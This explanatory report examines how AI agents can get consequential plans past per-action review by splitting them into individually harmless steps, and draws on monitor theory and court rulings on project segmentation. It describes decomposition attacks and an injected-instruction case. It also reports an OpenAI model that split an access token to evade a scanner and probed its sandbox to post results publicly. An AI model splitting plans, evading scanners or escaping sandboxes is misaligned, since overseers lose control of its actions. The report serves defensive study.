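# Preventing AI agents from splitting consequential plans into individually harmless steps

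## How AI agents are reviewed step by step, and what splitting is

An AI agent is a program built around a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It can search an inbox, edit files, run other programs or delete data. Some of these actions can do damage, so the companies that make agents usually check these actions before they run, mostly one at a time. As a result, a plan that any sensible reviewer would refuse can be approved if it reaches the reviewer in steps that each look harmless. This can happen without anyone intending it.

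### How an agent acts

An agent is essentially a language model running in a loop, as Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi explain in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026). At each turn, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to use a tool with particular inputs. For example, a call to the email tool might include a recipient, a subject and a body. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model takes its next turn. The action log is the record of every message, tool call and result, in order.

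Tool calls are the natural unit for studying agents, and most available statistics count them. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, rated nearly a million tool calls from its customers' agents. Almost half were software engineering. Most looked low-risk, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Anthropic acknowledges that it had to rate the calls in isolation and could not reconstruct how they combined into longer sequences. These figures therefore don't show when individually trivial calls add up to something consequential, as they can.

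### Who checks an action

Step review is oversight that allows or blocks each of an agent's actions separately. The reviewer that takes the least computing to run is a list of fixed rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the rules in Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. The agent may read and search files without asking, because reading changes nothing, and it may edit files inside the project folder, because the programmer can review those edits afterwards. Users can add rules that pre-approve or block specific tools, and blocking rules apply in every mode, according to Anthropic's documentation. Rules are fast and predictable, but they apply regardless of an action's purpose, and people write them carelessly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule pre-approving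 shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

A person can also do the checking. The agent shows the command it wants to run and waits for someone to click "approve". Claude Code's users approve 97% of these prompts, but they reject 39% of whole plans. Most of the commands are presumably fine, so the high approval rate is little evidence of careless review. To test how closely people read the prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced the command in one prompt with a clearly dangerous one. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

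The third option is to have a second model review the agent's actions. In Claude Code's "auto mode", which became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, a model judges each action that the fixed rules don't already settle. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the participants were working in code that wasn't theirs, so the exact gap may be different for a programmer guarding a real project. The planted command was also plainly dangerous by itself, so the test doesn't show how well a reviewer catches a harmful plan when no single step is bad.

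OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar arrangement. The agent works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and a reviewing model checks only requests to reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewing model checked the other 720 and refused seven.

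Both companies' reviewers can see some of what happened earlier. Claude Code's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls, but Anthropic strips out the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. The reviewer also treats commands joined on one line as a single action, and if the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the reviewer judges the file's contents. Some steps are therefore already grouped, but each verdict is still about the current action. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the job as deciding whether one specific boundary-crossing action should run.

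A monitor is a person or model that reads the action log and flags or stops harmful conduct. If it gives a verdict on every action, it is doing step review, but it can also judge the run as a whole. Whether judging the whole run works better is a major open question.

### Why review goes one step at a time

This is partly to save time and money. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in an afternoon, and a reviewer has to allow or block each risky one before it runs. Claude Code's reviewer does this in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking; it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000. If it objects, a second, slower stage reasons through the case, which lowers the wrongly blocked share to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, the full system let 17% through, compared with 6.6%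 for the first stage alone.

Human reviewers can catch more unsafe actions when they see more context, but they take longer. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied actions proposed by an agent, under four different displays. Those who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the next action took a median of 16 seconds per decision and approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact inputs, the user's original instructions and the full log took 39 seconds and still approved 32.5%. The sample is small, and unpaid volunteers may not behave like employees. Even so, the time difference gives product designers an obvious reason to choose the short prompt.

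Reviewing a single action also gives the reviewer something definite to decide, because the full command is available before it runs. A plan is much vaguer, since it may change ten minutes in and may never be written down. Checking before the command runs matters a great deal for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending data out of a company. When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex passes the reasons back to the agent, and in more than half of cases the agent then finds an acceptable way to continue without interrupting anyone.

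For short tasks the bargain is probably a good one. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code was about 45 seconds in early 2026, and a user can keep 45 seconds of work in mind. The long end is where it breaks down. Between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest stretches, the top one in a thousand, went from under 25 minutes to over 45, and by August Anthropic was describing models that people could leave running for hours. Task difficulty has grown too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in the working time of a human expert, before an agent fails at it half the time. In May 2026 it attached a warning to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks no longer gave reliable figures above 16 hours. (This measures difficulty. An agent usually finishes such a task several times faster than the human would.)

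Step review gets harder as runs get longer. Human reviewers get worse as prompts accumulate, as the 17% and 5% figures show. They are also less involved in complex work. In Anthropic's data, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, against 67% on complex ones. And to understand an action, a reviewer may need to see a step from hours earlier in the log. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a further problem, persistence. The company's earlier models tended to stop and go back to the user when they ran into a restriction. A newer one, trained to work alone for very long periods, kept trying, and once spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post a result to a public website. An agent that keeps trying has more chances to come upon a sequence of steps that no reviewer objects to.

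### What counts as splitting

Splitting means carrying out a plan in steps that each pass review when the plan as a whole would be refused, whether or not the agent intends this. If a reviewer approves a command that is dangerous by itself, that is an ordinary mistake that a better reviewer would fix, not splitting. Harmless work done in forty steps isn't splitting either, because the work as a whole would not be refused.

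Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Partway through, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and later it asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and allowed the agent to send files, and the filename is unremarkable. The action is forbidden because of where the file's contents came from, which is recorded several steps earlier in the log.

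One way to tell whether a reviewer would have refused the whole is to show the same reviewer both the whole and the separate steps. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) did this with nine language models as judges. The models approved nearly all the actions when they saw them one by one, but flagged the problem when they saw the two runs containing those actions side by side. The result shows that a judge with good judgement can still approve every piece. It does not show how common such failures are, because the researchers built the case with a program that searches for them.

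Splitting can also bypass a safeguard that relies on counting refusals. Claude Code and Codex both interrupt an agent after three refusals in a row, on the theory that an agent refused repeatedly is trying to do something it shouldn't. If every step of a split plan passes review, there are no refusals to trigger the interruption.

### Who does the dividing

Sometimes the user splits the plan. Someone who wants help with a crime, and knows the agent would refuse a direct request, can ask for it one step at a time. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. Pramod and colleagues define it as a sequence of requests that together achieve a harmful goal, though none does so alone. In one of their test cases, the agent drafts a deceptive email, sends it, collects the passwords that come back, logs in with them, and finally posts the stolen data to the attacker at the 68th message. Their harmful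 cases contain three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven, and come from a larger collection introduced in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. An outsider can also split the plan. In the invoice example, the agent copies the raw rows because a supplier's note contains planted instructions to do so.

In other cases the agent divides its own plan. OpenAI reports that, during internal use, a long-running model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting an access token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and reassembled them only when the program ran, so the scanner could not detect the whole token. This is a single incident, and the model divided a string of characters, not a month-long scheme. Its purpose is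 clear because it wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner, and a model that did not disclose this would be harder to catch.

In the remaining case, nobody splits the work with bad intent. Agents break large tasks into parts to get through them, as people do, and many hand parts to sub-agents, which are further copies of a model that each work on one piece. A sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's request would normally appear, so whatever the main agent asks for will, in Anthropic's phrase, "look fully authorized". Anthropic therefore runs its reviewer when the main agent delegates a task and again when the results come back. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a proposal for controlling fleets of agents, describes the same problem across separate programs, where one agent reads from a sensitive source and a later one writes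 related values into a different application. The data ends up where policy forbids it, even though none of the agents is malicious.

Looking for bad intent can help a reviewer detect a plan that a user or an agent has split deliberately. It doesn't help when the split is a by-product of ordinary work, because there is no such intent. The reviewer can then detect the problem only by looking at the combined effect of the steps.

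### An invented example, and an older version of the problem

Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its storage costs and lets it delete any single file it judges redundant. The files include twelve backup copies of the customer database. Over a few weeks, the agent deletes the copies one at a time until none is left. Each deletion saves a little money and is within the agent's permissions. If the agent had asked to delete all the backups, somebody would have said no.

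Under rules like those of Codex, which let a tool call within the allowed policy run without review, no reviewer would look at any of these deletions. The list of deletions would also be the same whether the agent had lost track of how many copies remained or had realized that single deletions attract no attention.

Courts and regulators dealt with plan splitting long before AI agents existed. A highway agency that must study the environmental harm of a large road has a reason to present it as several short ones. Lawyers call this practice segmentation or, more critically, piecemealing or salami-slicing. The experience of courts and regulators is directly relevant to whether an agent can get a harmful plan through step-by-step review by dividing it, and what would prevent that.

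## Why step-by-step approval can be beaten

Splitting a plan can defeat even a reviewer who judges every step correctly. This can happen in at least four ways, which are worth distinguishing because a fix for one may do nothing for another.

### Four ways harmless steps make a harmful whole

The simplest way to beat step-by-step approval is accumulation, where each step does a little of the same harm and the amounts add up. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that can transfer money, under a rule that no recipient may get more than a fixed sum per day. The assistant can break this rule with several small transfers to the same recipient, none of which looks too large on its own.

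Steps of any size can interact so that each is safe alone but the combination is not. Reading a customer database is ordinary office work, and so is sending an email to someone outside the company. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that an agent that does one and then the other may be leaking the database, which looking at either step alone won't reveal. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent diagnosing a failed software release. The agent is allowed to select a version of the program that nobody has reviewed, and to direct customers' traffic to whichever version it has selected. If it does both with no review in between, customers are running unreviewed code.

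An agent can also beat step-by-step approval through commitment, where an early step makes later ones hard to refuse. Suppose an agent told to cut storage costs cancels a contract that costs $10,000 a year and moves the company's data to a new supplier, which charges nothing for the first three months. A reviewer approves this because it saves money. When the trial ends, the new supplier asks for $15,000 a year. Returning to the old contract would cost $30,000 for the coming year, including $20,000 to move the data back, so the reviewer sensibly chooses to stay. Staying really is cheaper for the year at that point, so the reviewer isn't falling for the sunk cost fallacy. But if the agent had asked at the start to replace a $10,000 contract with a $15,000 one, the reviewer would have refused and kept the cheaper contract.

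In the last of the four, dispersal, no reviewer sees all the steps. Kaptein and colleagues imagine a financial institution with one agent on the advisory side, another on the trading side and an information barrier between them. The advisory agent reads confidential data about a pending deal. It then delegates a task to the trading agent, whose reply contains information related to the same deal. The advisory agent now holds both sets of information. Neither agent has broken its own rules, and only someone who could see both logs would notice that the barrier had failed.

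### Two worked examples

Suppose a company has three backup copies of a database, each with a 2% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008, or 8 in a million. Removing one copy raises the chance of losing every remaining copy to 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and removing two raises it to 0.02. The company has decided to tolerate a risk of at most 0.001, or 1 in a thousand.

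An agent asks to remove copy A, and some weeks later copy B. Each time, the reviewer works out what the removal would do to the original set of three. Without A the risk would be 0.0004, which passes. Without B it would also be 0.0004, which passes. The company now has one copy and a risk of 0.02, twenty times its ceiling. There is no guilty step to find here, since the agent could have made the requests in the opposite order with the same result. This is a pure case of interaction: each copy protects the company against the failure of the others, so the harm of removing one depends on how many remain. (The assumption of independence is doing a lot of work. Three copies in one building can burn together, and then the true starting risk is nowhere near 8 in a million.)

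As an example of accumulation, suppose an agent may spend up to $500 on any purchase without asking. If it makes forty purchases of $450, each one is within the limit and does as much harm as any other, but the agent has spent $18,000 without asking anyone.

Giving the reviewer up-to-date figures is enough for the backups but not for the purchases, as the second row of this table shows.

| What the reviewer compares with the limit | Removing the second backup (ceiling 0.001) | Making the second purchase (limit $500) |
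|---|---|---|
| The step alone, as if no other step had happened | 0.0004: passes | $450: passes |
| The change since the previous step | 0.0196: fails | $450: passes |
| The state after the step, counting everything since a fixed starting point | 0.02: fails | $900: fails |

A reviewer who looks only at the latest change catches the backup removal, because the second removal adds far more risk than the first. The same reviewer misses the purchases, because each one adds only $450, no matter how many came before. The reviewer would catch both by measuring the combined effect of all the steps so far, plus the proposed one, from a fixed starting point of three copies and zero dollars spent.

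The $500 limit is probably too strict for total spending, so the company would want a second, larger limit. A total limit of $5,000 would allow eleven purchases ($4,950) and block the twelfth. The company would still have to choose how far back to count (the lookback window) and what starting state to measure from (the baseline), and a bad choice of either would again let split plans through. For the storage agent with twelve copies of the customer database, the same method would allow ten deletions and refuse the eleventh, which would leave a single copy.

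None of this helps with dispersal. Suppose ten agents, each with its own payment card and reviewer, make four of the forty purchases each. Every reviewer measures from a fixed starting point and correctly gets $1,800, well under $5,000, but the company has again spent $18,000. The same failure happens with the backups if two reviewers at different sites each approve a removal based on last month's inventory, which lists three copies. The method also does little about commitment. It would show that the new storage contract costs $5,000 a year more than the old one, but the reviewer would learn this only when switching back costs even more.

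### What a reviewer without memory cannot forbid

The examples suggest that the reviewer has to know what happened earlier. A short proof shows that this knowledge is necessary, however good the reviewer's judgement is.

Suppose the reviewer's answer depends only on the action in front of it, so the reviewer always approves or always rejects a given action. Let S be the set of approved actions. A run gets through exactly when every action in it belongs to S, regardless of order or repetition. If a and b are both in S, then "a then b" gets through as well. The reviewer can stop that sequence only by removing a or b from S, which also stops every harmless run in which the removed action occurs without the other.

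The argument holds however clever the reviewer is, and even if its decisions are unpredictable. If a reviewer with no memory allows a with probability p and b with probability q, "a then b" gets through with probability p × q. To stop that sequence 99 times in 100, the reviewer must keep p × q at or below 0.01, which requires blocking at least one of the two actions at least 90% of the time. An agent that can ask again after a refusal will succeed with probability higher than p × q.

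*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) ranks monitors by how much of the past they keep, with memoryless monitors at the bottom. Zhu and Wang prove the corresponding result for agents, using the unreviewed software as their example. In the safe run, the agent selects the version, records a review, and directs traffic to that version; in the unsafe run, it skips the review. The last action is identical in both runs, so a reviewer who sees only that action must give the same answer both times and will be wrong about one of the runs.

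Zhu and Wang also ran tests on 48 pairs of small workflows. In each pair, one run stays within its task and the other drifts away from it using the same tools. A plain list of permitted actions let 33 of the 48 drifted runs reach a state that the task forbade. A reviewer that also received the declared purpose of each step refused 9 runs, compared with 4 for the plain list, but 33 still reached a forbidden state. A check that kept the history and looked at the agent's proposed continuation prevented all the drifted runs from reaching a forbidden state and let all 48 well-behaved runs finish. It did let through 11 drifted runs that went wrong in other ways, such as using an out-of-date approval. Zhu and Wang built the cases to exhibit the problem, so the rate of 33 in 48 doesn't measure how often agents reach forbidden states in ordinary use.

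An agent's designers can get around the proof by putting the relevant history into the action itself. If a request to delete a backup includes a count of the copies remaining, the reviewer can refuse the second deletion without remembering the first. A purchase request could likewise show the account balance. Fong notes more generally that how much a monitor has to remember depends heavily on what counts as an event, and that if every event includes its position in the sequence, quite a weak monitor can do everything a strong one can. Adding history to the action is often the easiest fix, but the designers must know in advance which facts about the past will matter.

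The proof applies to fixed rules, like the pre-approved commands that many users of coding agents write. It doesn't apply to a reviewer like Claude Code's, which sees the agent's earlier tool calls. Such a reviewer has the information it needs to refuse "a then b", though it may still fail to notice how the two steps combine.

### What a monitor with memory can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines monitors that track a program's steps and halt the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can base its decision on what the program has done so far and what it is about to do, but not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Much of the later work on how much memory helps a monitor builds on this paper.

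Schneider describes such a monitor as an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a set of states. Each state allows certain steps, and each allowed step either keeps the machine in that state or moves it to another. If the program attempts any other step, the monitor stops it. The paper's first example, a rule against sending messages after reading a file, needs two states. In the starting state, "no file read yet", the program may do anything, and reading a file moves the machine to the state "file read", where the program may do anything except send. The monitor needs only one bit of memory to enforce this rule, while a reviewer with no memory could enforce it only by banning reading or sending altogether.

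Schneider then proves that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, a computer science term that predates AI safety. Roughly, a safety property is a rule that some definite bad thing never happens. More exactly, the rule must meet three conditions. It must be possible to decide whether a run obeys the rule by looking at that run alone. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens afterwards can make it acceptable. And any run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps, so that the monitor has a point at which to act.

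This is mostly good news for stopping split plans, because "total spending never exceeds $5,000", "there are never fewer than two backups" and the rule about unreviewed software are all safety properties. Ray proves a similar result for agents that use tools, showing that a gate that rules on each action before it happens can enforce exactly the safety properties its memory can track. To enforce the daily cap on transfers, for instance, the gate needs one running total for each recipient and day.

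Ray's result assumes that the gate gets correct answers to questions like "does this email contain personal data?" In practice, a language model has to answer them, and it is sometimes wrong. If the model misses a violation with probability b, and an agent commits H violations over a long run, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − b)^H, assuming independent errors. With a miss rate of 1% and a hundred violations, that chance is 63%. Unlike in splitting, each of these steps is bad by itself, but a monitor for long-running agents has to handle both problems.

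A monitor that checks one run at a time cannot enforce some rules. The important one for agents is a ban on information flow, meaning that a given person should be unable to learn a secret from what the agent does. Suppose an agent knows whether a merger is going ahead, and sends its routine report on Monday if it is and on Tuesday if it isn't. Anyone who knows the arrangement can learn the secret from the day the report arrives. But the complete log of one run shows only a routine report sent on a Monday. Detecting the leak requires knowing that the report would have gone out on Tuesday if the merger were off, which is a fact about another run. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the formal languages developed for rules that involve comparing several runs.

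Monitors can't guarantee that something good will eventually happen, either. If the rule is "the agent must eventually restore the backup", a monitor never has a point at which to step in, because an agent that hasn't restored it yet still might. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) finds the same limit in a gate on an agent's bookings. The gate can block a wrong booking but can't make the agent place the right one, and the remaining failures are things the agent didn't do.

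A monitor can get around the problem of information flow by enforcing something stricter, such as the rule against sending after reading. That rule stops leaks of what was in the file, but it also stops every innocent email from an agent that has opened a document. A monitor that blocks everything never breaks a safety property. The difficulty is to write a rule that stops the harmful sequences without stopping too much else, and a rule that ignores what the agent has found out will often be too blunt. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a policy engine for agents, gives the example of a refund. The agent learns the right recipient and amount only when it reads the transaction history, so nobody can write them into the rule beforehand. The agent's permitted next steps therefore have to depend on the data it has seen as well as on its earlier actions.

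Whoever writes the rule also has to identify every way of performing each step. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and that a rule against sending does little if it misses one. This concern is more serious with agents that write code. Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent can write a small function that sends email directly, bypassing the monitored email tool.

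### How little memory can be enough

In theory, the memory may have to grow without limit. Schneider's example is a rule that a quantity must always equal the sum of its earlier values, which can be as large as you like. He argues that, in practice, real security rules need only modest storage.

Fong makes this more precise by studying monitors that record only which events have happened, not in what order or how many times. This is a severe restriction, but such a monitor can still enforce "no b once a has happened" by checking whether a is in its set of past events. It can also protect the backups if the removal of each copy counts as a separate event. When the agent asks to remove copy B, the monitor blocks the request because "removed A" is already in the set.

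A monitor that stores only the set of past events can't track repeated purchases. If "buy something for $450" is always the same event, the set is the same after forty purchases as after one, so the monitor needs a counter, or purchases with serial numbers. It also fails when order matters, as Fong proves with a small example. Suppose the only complete runs allowed are a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c. After the first two steps, the set contains a and b in either case, so the monitor can't determine whether c or d should come next. If it accepts both permitted runs, it also accepts a, b, d, c, which the rule forbids.

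The best-known rule that needs only such a set comes from finance. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) considers an analyst at a firm that advises many companies, who must not advise one company while holding inside information about its competitor. The firm sorts its files by company and groups competing companies into classes. Suppose it has files on Bank-A, Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B. A new analyst may open any of them, but once she opens one oil company's files, she can't open the other's. She can still open Bank-A's, because banks and oil companies don't compete.

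The rule lets her open either oil company's files, but not both companies' files. A reviewer with no memory of what she had opened could enforce this only by choosing the company for her in advance, which would take away the free choice that the policy is meant to preserve. Brewer and Nash's system needs to store only a table of which files each person has opened, not when, how often, or why.

Some monitors for AI agents take a similar approach. *ActGov* (2026) describes one that reduces the agent's history to a limited set of records, such as whether the agent has an obligation outstanding, and checks its rules against those. This makes the verdicts predictable, and the monitor doesn't have to read thousands of lines of log before every action. The drawback is that whoever chooses the records has to foresee which facts about the past will matter. A monitor that tracks which files an agent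 has read and where it has sent messages will catch a leak, but will probably miss the deletion of the last backup. The records also have to be accurate. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats a trustworthy record of where data came from as a precondition for enforcing any rule that depends on history.

### Whose memory it is

Brewer and Nash also insist that the table have a row for each human user, not for each program the user runs. Otherwise an analyst could open Oil Company-A's files in one program and Oil Company-B's in another, and neither program's record would show a conflict. Similarly, if the monitor starts a new record for every sub-agent, the main agent can obtain any forbidden combination by delegating the parts, whether or not it means to.

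Even keeping one row per person leaves a gap. Suppose one analyst has access to Oil Company-A and Bank-A, and another to Oil Company-B and Bank-A. Both are following the rule. But if the first copies something from Oil Company-A's files into Bank-A's, the second can read it and will then know about both oil companies. Brewer and Nash close this gap with a second rule. Roughly, a person may write to a company's files only if she can't read confidential material about any other company. They prove that confidential information then stays within its own company's files. The rule is very restrictive, because an analyst who has opened the files of two companies can no longer write to either.

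Schneider shows that monitors running side by side enforce all of their separate rules and nothing beyond them. Schneider presents this as a convenience, because the designer of a large system can give each part its own simple monitor. But monitors that each watch one agent can cover the whole system only if the rule for the whole system breaks up into rules for the individual agents.

Dividing a rule among separate monitors sometimes works. A company that wants its ten agents to spend no more than $5,000 between them can give each one a total limit of $500. No monitor needs to know about the others. If each purchase is $450, each agent can make only one, so together they will spend at most $4,500. The drawback is that an agent with a good reason to spend $900 can't, even when the other nine have spent nothing. A limit on removing backups is harder to divide, since permission to remove "two-thirds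 of a copy" means nothing. The company could let only one agent remove copies, or make every agent consult the same up-to-date inventory. There may be no satisfactory way to divide the information barrier rule, because what counts as a breach depends on what both agents know.

The alternative is a single monitor that covers multiple agents. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents one, called FORGE, which can follow a piece of data through a chain of events from one agent to another and base its decision on the whole chain. Such a monitor can only follow events that reach it. If the steps run through two companies, or through a colleague's private laptop, there may be no one able to monitor them all.

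### When the monitor recognises the plan too late

Even a single monitor that observes every step, retains the full history and has the right rule may detect the harm only when the last step arrives. How much this matters depends on what the earlier steps have already done.

With the database and the email, blocking the email prevents all of the harm, because reading the data did no damage. The outcome is also fairly good with the backups, because the company still has two copies when the monitor refuses the second removal. With the purchases, a monitor with a $5,000 limit stops the agent after it has spent $4,950, so part of the harm has already happened. That may be acceptable, since the company chose the limit, but the monitor doesn't get the money back.

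The worst cases are those where stopping halfway is worse than either finishing or never starting. If an agent deletes the old version of a customer database and a monitor stops it before it can install the new one, the company has no database. So if the new version breaks a rule, the monitor has no good option. The agent's deletion has committed the monitor, just as the reviewer was committed in the storage contract example.

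*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) comes nearest to a formal account of this. It distinguishes actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe, most obviously the passing of time. A monitor can enforce "no logins for three minutes after a failure" because it can block the logins, even though it can't prevent the failure. It can't enforce "every request must get a delivery within three minutes", because once someone has made a request, the monitor can neither stop the clock nor make the delivery itself. This second rule is a safety property in Schneider's sense, so a monitor of this kind can't enforce every safety property.

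Ray finds a related difficulty with a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A monitor could enforce this rule if it could hold each payment until the confirmation appeared. But if it has to decide before the money leaves, and nobody can recall the money afterwards, it may allow a payment that is never confirmed or block one that the agent would have confirmed.

Asking a person to approve the final, consequential step doesn't solve this. As Kaptein and colleagues observe, the path to the approval may already contain the violation. An agent can also reach the approval through a series of innocuous steps that make yes the only reasonable answer. Alongside checks that ran during the workflow, Zhu and Wang tested one that examined only the final state. It detected all 33 runs that had reached a forbidden state, but only after they had taken effect.

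In principle, a monitor can do better than Schneider's only if it has information about what comes next. Zhu and Wang's full system gets this from the agent, which has to submit each new subgoal before pursuing it, along with every sequence of actions that might follow. The checker compares these with what the user approved, and it rejected 38 of the 48 drifted plans before the agent had taken any action with outside effects. But the system does this in a small, closed world, where someone has to describe the task, the permitted actions and the forbidden states beforehand in a fixed vocabulary, and the checker ignores anything the agent writes in ordinary language. Few of the jobs people give agents come with such a description.

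## Deciding whether several steps are one project: the tests courts use

A monitor can add up an agent's purchases, and a reviewer can refuse a plan as a whole, only once it is clear which steps belong together. Courts have made this kind of decision about roads, pipelines and housing estates for about fifty years. Their tests for identifying a divided project differ from place to place, but most depend on whether anyone would carry out one piece without the others.

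### What an impact assessment is, and what a developer gains by dividing

An environmental impact assessment is a study of how a proposed project would affect its surroundings, which officials must consider before approving the project. In the European Union, the study covers people, wildlife, land, water, air, climate and cultural heritage, and the developer must describe the alternatives it considered. The public gets at least 30 days to comment, according to the European Commission's *Environmental Impact Assessment of Projects* (2022), a collection of EU court rulings. Officials may still approve a project that the study shows to be harmful, but only after they and the public have seen what the harm would be.

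EU law requires an environmental assessment for some projects, for example every road of four or more lanes that is at least 10 km long. For many others, national authorities first decide whether the effects are likely to be significant, which is called screening. A company that wants to build a 12 km four-lane road could therefore avoid the automatic requirement by applying to build two 6 km roads. Ireland used to exempt certain kinds of project if they fell below a set size. The EU's highest court ruled against this, partly because developers could escape assessment by dividing a project into smaller sections, according to the environmental news service edie.

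Federal agencies in the United States review a project's environmental effects in two stages, which are defined in *Terminology and Index* (2010) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the government office that wrote the federal rules. An agency first writes a concise environmental assessment. If this shows no significant effects, the agency issues a "finding of no significant impact". Otherwise it must prepare a detailed environmental impact statement. A developer whose project would need the detailed statement benefits from dividing it into parts that each need only the assessment.

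CEQA Developments, a blog on California environmental law by the real estate firm Miller Starr Regalia, describes two more ways a developer can gain by splitting a project. A developer who describes only the first segment discloses less harm and gets approval more easily. Once built, that segment becomes part of the baseline against which officials compare the next one, which makes the baseline more favorable to the developer.

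In *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), a case about works on Madrid's M-30 ring road, the European Court of Justice held that developers can't avoid environmental assessment by splitting projects. Several projects must not all escape assessment if, taken together, they are likely to have significant effects. The ruling made little difference in Madrid, where the road was almost complete by then (Transport & Environment, *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment*). The same court later applied the rule to a power line across a national border. According to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, a country that must assess high-voltage lines longer than 15 km has to assess a cross-border line of that length even if less than 15 km of it lies on its own territory.

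This rule does little to help officials tell one divided project from two separate projects whose effects add up. If two applications are parts of one project, officials have to assess the whole project before they approve any part, but separate projects can go ahead on their own timetables, and officials assessing one need only take the other's effects into account.

### Connected actions in the United States

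Under the American rules then in force, agencies had to discuss "connected actions" in the same impact statement. The Council on Environmental Quality treated actions as connected if they met any of these conditions:

- they automatically trigger other actions that may need an impact statement;
- they cannot or will not proceed unless other actions happen first or at the same time;
- they are interdependent parts of a larger action and depend on it for their justification.

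A factory that can't open until somebody builds a power line to it is connected to the power line. The condition about justification also covers pieces that would work alone but that nobody would have a reason to build alone.

The rules also required agencies to combine proposals whose effects are significant only when added together. And they ruled out one excuse in advance: an agency could not avoid a finding of significance by calling an action temporary or by breaking it into small parts. (Agencies have loosened the rules since 2025, and the environmental law group Earthjustice has objected to how one new version treats connected actions.)

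Judges added their own tests. In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, cited a 1987 case in which planners had replaced a large subway project with a shorter line. The court had allowed the agency to review the shorter line alone because the line had logical end points and substantial independent utility, left officials free to consider alternatives, and did not irretrievably commit federal money to closely related projects.

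A segment has independent utility if it would be worth building even if nobody built the rest. It has logical end points ("logical termini") if it starts and stops where it does for a reason, as a highway joining two cities does. The conditions about alternatives and money guard against commitment, which was the problem in the storage contract example.

### One pipeline in four applications

The 2014 case concerned the eastern leg of the 300 Line, which carries natural gas from wells in western Pennsylvania to New Jersey. The line dates from the 1950s, and this leg was almost entirely 24-inch pipe. Between 2010 and 2013 its owner, Tennessee Gas, laid a second, 30-inch pipe beside the old one and connected the two. The company needed permission from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses pipelines between states, and applied for it in four parts.

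| Project | Dates | New pipe |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Line Project | Approved May 2010, finished November 2011 | About 130 miles, in eight sections |
| Northeast Supply Diversification Project | Application November 2010 | 6.8 miles, in one section |
| Northeast Project | Application March 2011, approved May 2012 | 40 miles, in five sections |
| MPP Project | Application December 2011 | 7.9 miles, in one section |

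The 300 Line Project left seven gaps where gas still flowed only through the old pipe. The other three projects filled these gaps, closing one, five and one respectively. When Tennessee Gas had finished, the fifteen new sections formed a continuous upgrade of almost 200 miles.

FERC reviewed each application separately. It wrote a short assessment of the Northeast Project, found no significant impact and approved the project, without considering the other three. Environmental groups had asked FERC from the start to look at the whole upgrade. By their count, the Northeast Project cleared 265 acres of forest, while the four projects together permanently cleared 628.

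FERC's main defence was that each project stood alone because Tennessee Gas had sold the additional capacity from each one under separate contracts, to different customers at different times. The D.C. Circuit rejected this for several reasons. FERC requires a pipeline company to show that it can pay for a new project without a subsidy from existing customers, so Tennessee Gas had to sign contracts before each upgrade and would have had separate contracts however it divided the work. Under FERC's argument, the company could have applied for the pipeline a hundred yards at a time, as long as it found a buyer for the capacity that each hundred yards added.

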